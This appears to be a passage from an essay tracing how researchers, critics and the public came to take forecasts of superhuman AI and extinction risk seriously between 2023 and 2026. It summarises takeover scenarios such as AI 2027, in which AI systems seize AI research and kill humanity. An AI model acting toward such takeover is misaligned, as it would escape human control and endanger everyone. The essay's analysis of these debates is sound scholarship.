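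Goertzel wants AGI but doesn't believe that language models contain sparks of it. He still says the systems were working better than researchers had expected, so that AGI "genuinely started to seem more plausible". Shazeda Ahmed, a critic of the AI safety community, says in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, that many sceptics on the edges of that community suddenly became very concerned when ChatGPT came out. She also calls its release a marketing stunt. Goertzel and Ahmed agree about very little else, so their agreement that the systems' performance changed minds is fairly good evidence that it did.

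### Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer believed that.

He gave his reasons in an interview with Heaven that month. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections, and he estimated that the largest language models had at most one trillion. Yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person, so perhaps its way of learning was better than the brain's. Digital systems can also share what they learn faster than people, who have to teach each other with words. If 10,000 identical copies of a model each study something different, they can combine the changes to their connections, so that every copy knows what all the others have learned.

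The comparison of connections is only suggestive. GPT-4 was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so its greater knowledge may come from more data rather than a better way of learning. The point about sharing is stronger because it depends on how digital computers work, not on an estimate of intelligence. It was hardly new, though, since Moravec had predicted in 1998 that large computers would learn and pass the results to smaller machines.

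Hinton had also accepted the argument about danger well before 2023. At a meeting in London that the *New Yorker* described in 2015, he told Bostrom that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. He expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070, and said he continued his research because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". Over the next eight years, he revised his timeline much more than his view of the danger.

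Yoshua Bengio gave a similar account in 2023. He wrote that he had known about the arguments for years but had not taken them seriously enough, partly because researchers like to feel good about their work. Before ChatGPT he had expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but afterwards he thought it might take between five and twenty years. So hearing the argument, even from people he respected, wasn't enough while he believed that the danger was remote.

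Douglas Hofstadter had the most to retract. In 2007 he had called Kurzweil's and Moravec's books a mixture of rubbish and good ideas. He believed that thought requires loops, in which a system's activity feeds back into itself, and his most famous book was about them. In a summer 2023 podcast interview, he said he had never imagined that deep thinking could come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction. He now feared that machines would soon leave people far behind. That same summer, however, he complained in *The Atlantic* about how badly GPT-4 imitated his writing.

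All three men said that results had changed their minds, and none credited Yudkowsky with a better argument. But results weren't the only influence on them. Fisher and Severini report that Hinton attributes the difference between optimists and pessimists about AI to temperament, and his own fears to being "mildly depressed".

### Two warnings in the spring of 2023

Two events in 2023 allow a comparison between speakers when almost the same evidence was available. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. On 29 March, *TIME* published an article in which Yudkowsky predicted that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent machine under present conditions, "literally everyone on Earth will die". A reporter read this out at a White House briefing the next day, and people in the room laughed.

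On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published its statement, a single 22-word sentence calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Amodei, who by then ran Anthropic. When a reporter asked about it at the White House, the press secretary answered seriously that the government had to reduce AI's risks before it could seize the opportunities. The UN Secretary-General cited the warning within two weeks. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) records that the president of the European Commission repeated it in the European Parliament, and that in 2024 Bengio became chair of a working group on the Commission's code of practice for AI.

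Nobody had discovered much about AI in those two months, so new evidence can't explain the difference. The signatories' reputations probably explain a lot of it, but the two texts also made different claims. Yudkowsky said that everyone would die, and that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban. People might have ridiculed Hinton too if he had called for air strikes. The signatories said only that there was a risk worth reducing, a claim that someone who put the risk at 2% could accept.

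The comparison also concerns politicians and reporters, who have to rely on reputation more than AI researchers do. Among researchers, the order of events suggests that evidence came before reputation. After seeing what language models could do, Hinton and Bengio changed their predictions of when superhuman machines would arrive. Their reputations then made it easier for colleagues to say the same. Yudkowsky had warned of the danger for about twenty years without having that effect on the field.

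### Researchers who were not persuaded

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, saw the same systems and came to the opposite conclusion. He thinks language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, and he has dismissed fears of extinction in much ruder terms than Ng used. The three men are about equally eminent, so deferring to the most celebrated researcher doesn't settle the question.

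One of LeCun's arguments is a short calculation. A language model writes its answer one piece at a time. If each piece has a probability *e* of taking the answer off the right path, and the model can never get back, then the chance that an answer of *n* pieces is still correct is:

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each piece of an answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, an answer of 100 pieces has a 37% chance of being right, and one of 500 pieces has less than a 1% chance. The calculation is correct, but its assumptions are doubtful. Models can notice a mistake and go back, and newer ones learn to do so in training. They also write long programs that work, which would be nearly impossible if every small error ruined the result. LeCun's argument that machines learn little about the physical world from text is stronger, and progress in that area has been much slower.

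Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. The forecast has held up badly, but his complaint that such systems confidently state falsehoods has held up better. In 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of the most powerful models for six months. He doubted that AGI was near, but he didn't think this made the existing companies safe.

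In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to matter about as much as electricity, and to take decades to do so. They argue that an invention changes society only after people have built products from it, learned to use them and reorganised their work. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric power, because owners had to redesign whole buildings around it. In dangerous work, people have good reasons to go slowly. One tool for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and it missed about two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

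This is a good reason to distrust anyone who jumps from a test score to a date for mass unemployment. It is a weaker argument against an intelligence explosion, because AI companies can adopt their own tools without asking a hospital or a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that research has bottlenecks too, and that people will keep more control over powerful systems than the forecasts assume. Neither reply depends on who the forecasters are. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor and some of the forecasters they had criticised published a list of points they agreed on, including that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if somebody built and deployed it soon.

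### Do the forecasts serve the companies?

Since about 2023, many critics have treated AGI more as a sales pitch than as a crank idea. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the promise of AGI keeps money flowing into chips and data centres, and lets companies excuse present harms by pointing to future benefits. The institute cites a report that Microsoft and OpenAI had defined AGI in their contract as a system that can make $100 billion in profits. It also cites the 2025 AAAI survey, in which 84% of respondents thought neural networks alone were not enough for AGI.

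Heaven compared AGI to a conspiracy theory in October 2025. He wrote that such theories are flexible enough to survive failure and promise a better future, even salvation, to people who uncover a hidden truth. He admitted that the comparison was imperfect and that the technical results were real. His latest example of believers moving their dates followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5 that summer, which disappointed many enthusiasts but left them still expecting AGI. When Heaven suggested to Krueger that AGI was an article of faith, Krueger answered that the people acting on faith were those who are sure it won't happen.

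Heaven's evidence about motives is more damaging. A senior executive at an AI company said that AGI always has to be six months to a year away, because the company couldn't recruit people from Jane Street, a high-paying trading firm, if AGI were any further off, and would have no reason to hire them if it were any closer.

Warnings can also serve a company's interests. Transformer uses the term "safety-washing" for companies announcing that AI could be catastrophic and then presenting themselves as the responsible people to build it first. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fisher and Severini quote, suspects some executives of wanting regulation that would keep out new competitors. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, argues that academic work on existential risk supports the industry's ambitions. He also claims that Bostrom never explains how superintelligence would arise, but Bostrom's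 book has a chapter on possible routes.

Arguments about motive fit almost any statement. A company may predict wonders to attract investors and disasters to impress them. Andreessen invests in AI, and LeCun worked for Meta when he dismissed the danger, so they could equally be accused of protecting their business interests. It is more useful to look at people who gave something up to speak. Hinton gave up his job. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. Good and Vinge also had no AGI industry to promote when they made their forecasts.

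Commercial interest therefore can't explain where the forecasts came from, but it probably affects which ones the public hears. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that there was "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Another former employee described policy, communications and legal staff combing through research papers for anything unflattering. It makes sense, then, to discount a company's cheerful predictions more heavily than warnings from people who have left it. (Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for much AI safety research, so the outlet has an interest of its own, though the article is mostly a criticism of that research community.)

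### Ahmed's study of the AI safety community

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Ahmed had met people who worried about superintelligence, and she remembered them as a tight group on the edge of academic events. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried began giving them large sums through his FTX Future Fund. She and four colleagues at Princeton began by examining the fund's grants to find out who did this work and how outsiders came to join.

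In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues analysed four kinds of activity in the AI safety community: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping movements had become one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They illustrated this with an imaginary student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group and takes a job at a company that builds language models. She reads safety research on the community's forums in her spare time, and eventually notices that her old reading group's ideas are influencing governments.

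Some people joined for the money or the community. Ahmed found computer science professors who had used money from the fund to take a term off teaching, without asking about the beliefs behind the fund. Others told her that they liked the community but didn't agree with all the ideas. The futurists' separate institutions had once made them look like a sect, but could now offer people salaries and company.

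The study is better at explaining how a belief spreads than at showing whether it is reasonable, since any successful young field has training programmes, prizes and loyal members. Ahmed is less neutral in interviews, where she speaks of hype and says many researchers regard the work as pseudoscientific. Gieryn found the same vocabulary in disputes over the boundaries of science.

FTX's collapse in November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, was a rough test of how much the fund mattered. When the research began, Ahmed had asked her colleagues why their work would still be worth doing if the community dissolved within a year, but the community grew. Other donors remained, and Coefficient Giving alone has spent more than $205 million on the subject since January 2024. Still, the community gained influence after losing its most extravagant patron, which suggests that ChatGPT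 helped it more than his money had.

### Who is still an outsider

Two publications from 2025 received very different treatment, although both warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. In April, Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published "AI 2027", a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. It has one ending in which the machines kill humanity and one in which people slow down in time. Bengio recommended reading it, but noted that nobody has a crystal ball. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, said he had read it. Marcus thought it worked better as a thriller than as a forecast.

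The most detailed criticism came from a pseudonymous physicist who writes as titotal. In one version of the authors' model, the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes *D* months, the total time for all of them is:

D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = 10D

With a first doubling of four and a half months, the model fits infinitely many doublings into 45 months, so it predicts extremely capable machines within four years, however weak today's machines are. Moravec's critics had mostly told him that his dates were absurd, but titotal worked through the equations, and the authors answered at length and later revised the model.

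Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that September. It became a bestseller, with endorsements from former national security officials, the actor Stephen Fry and the physicist Max Tegmark. Heaven wrote that it made "wild claims, with little evidence", and the *New York Times* had called Yudkowsky "Silicon Valley's version of a doomsday preacher". A month later Hinton, Bengio and thousands of others signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

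The signatories and the book call for something similar, but the book predicts disaster with far more certainty and accepts a risk of nuclear war to enforce its ban. These differences justify some of the difference in tone, but they don't explain all of it. Krueger, a professor who has been research director of the British government's AI Security Institute, told Heaven that the world was on track to build superhuman systems that "will kill everybody". Yudkowsky has readers in every big laboratory but no comparable position. At a dinner in late 2023, Thiel reportedly warned Altman that Yudkowsky had "programmed half the people in your company", and Altman tried not to roll his eyes.

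Some critics of AGI now describe themselves as the outsiders. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf edited the journal issue that included Ahmed's study and Gebru and Torres's paper. They say that several contributions had struggled to get published, and that earlier reviewers had found them too negative about the computing community or discouraged the contributors from naming power as a problem. Editors rejected many papers for ordinary reasons too, and this is the contributors' side. But their account closely resembles what AGI researchers said in 2008, when they had to start their own conference.

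### The laboratories in 2026

By 2026 the companies' own staff were discussing the prospect of superhuman machines in public. In July employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September Amodei wrote in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, "is starting to happen across the industry". Ten years earlier he and his co-authors had avoided such claims so that they could discuss a cleaning robot without arguing about superintelligence.

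The same month, Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others published a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. In 2009 Horvitz and Selman had attributed such ideas to futurists and science-fiction authors. The evidence has changed since their panel met, because AI systems can now do part of the work of AI research. But measurements from September 2026 suggest that this feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. These researchers took up Good's hypothesis while its central assumption was still unproven, as Yudkowsky had been asking the field to do for most of his life.
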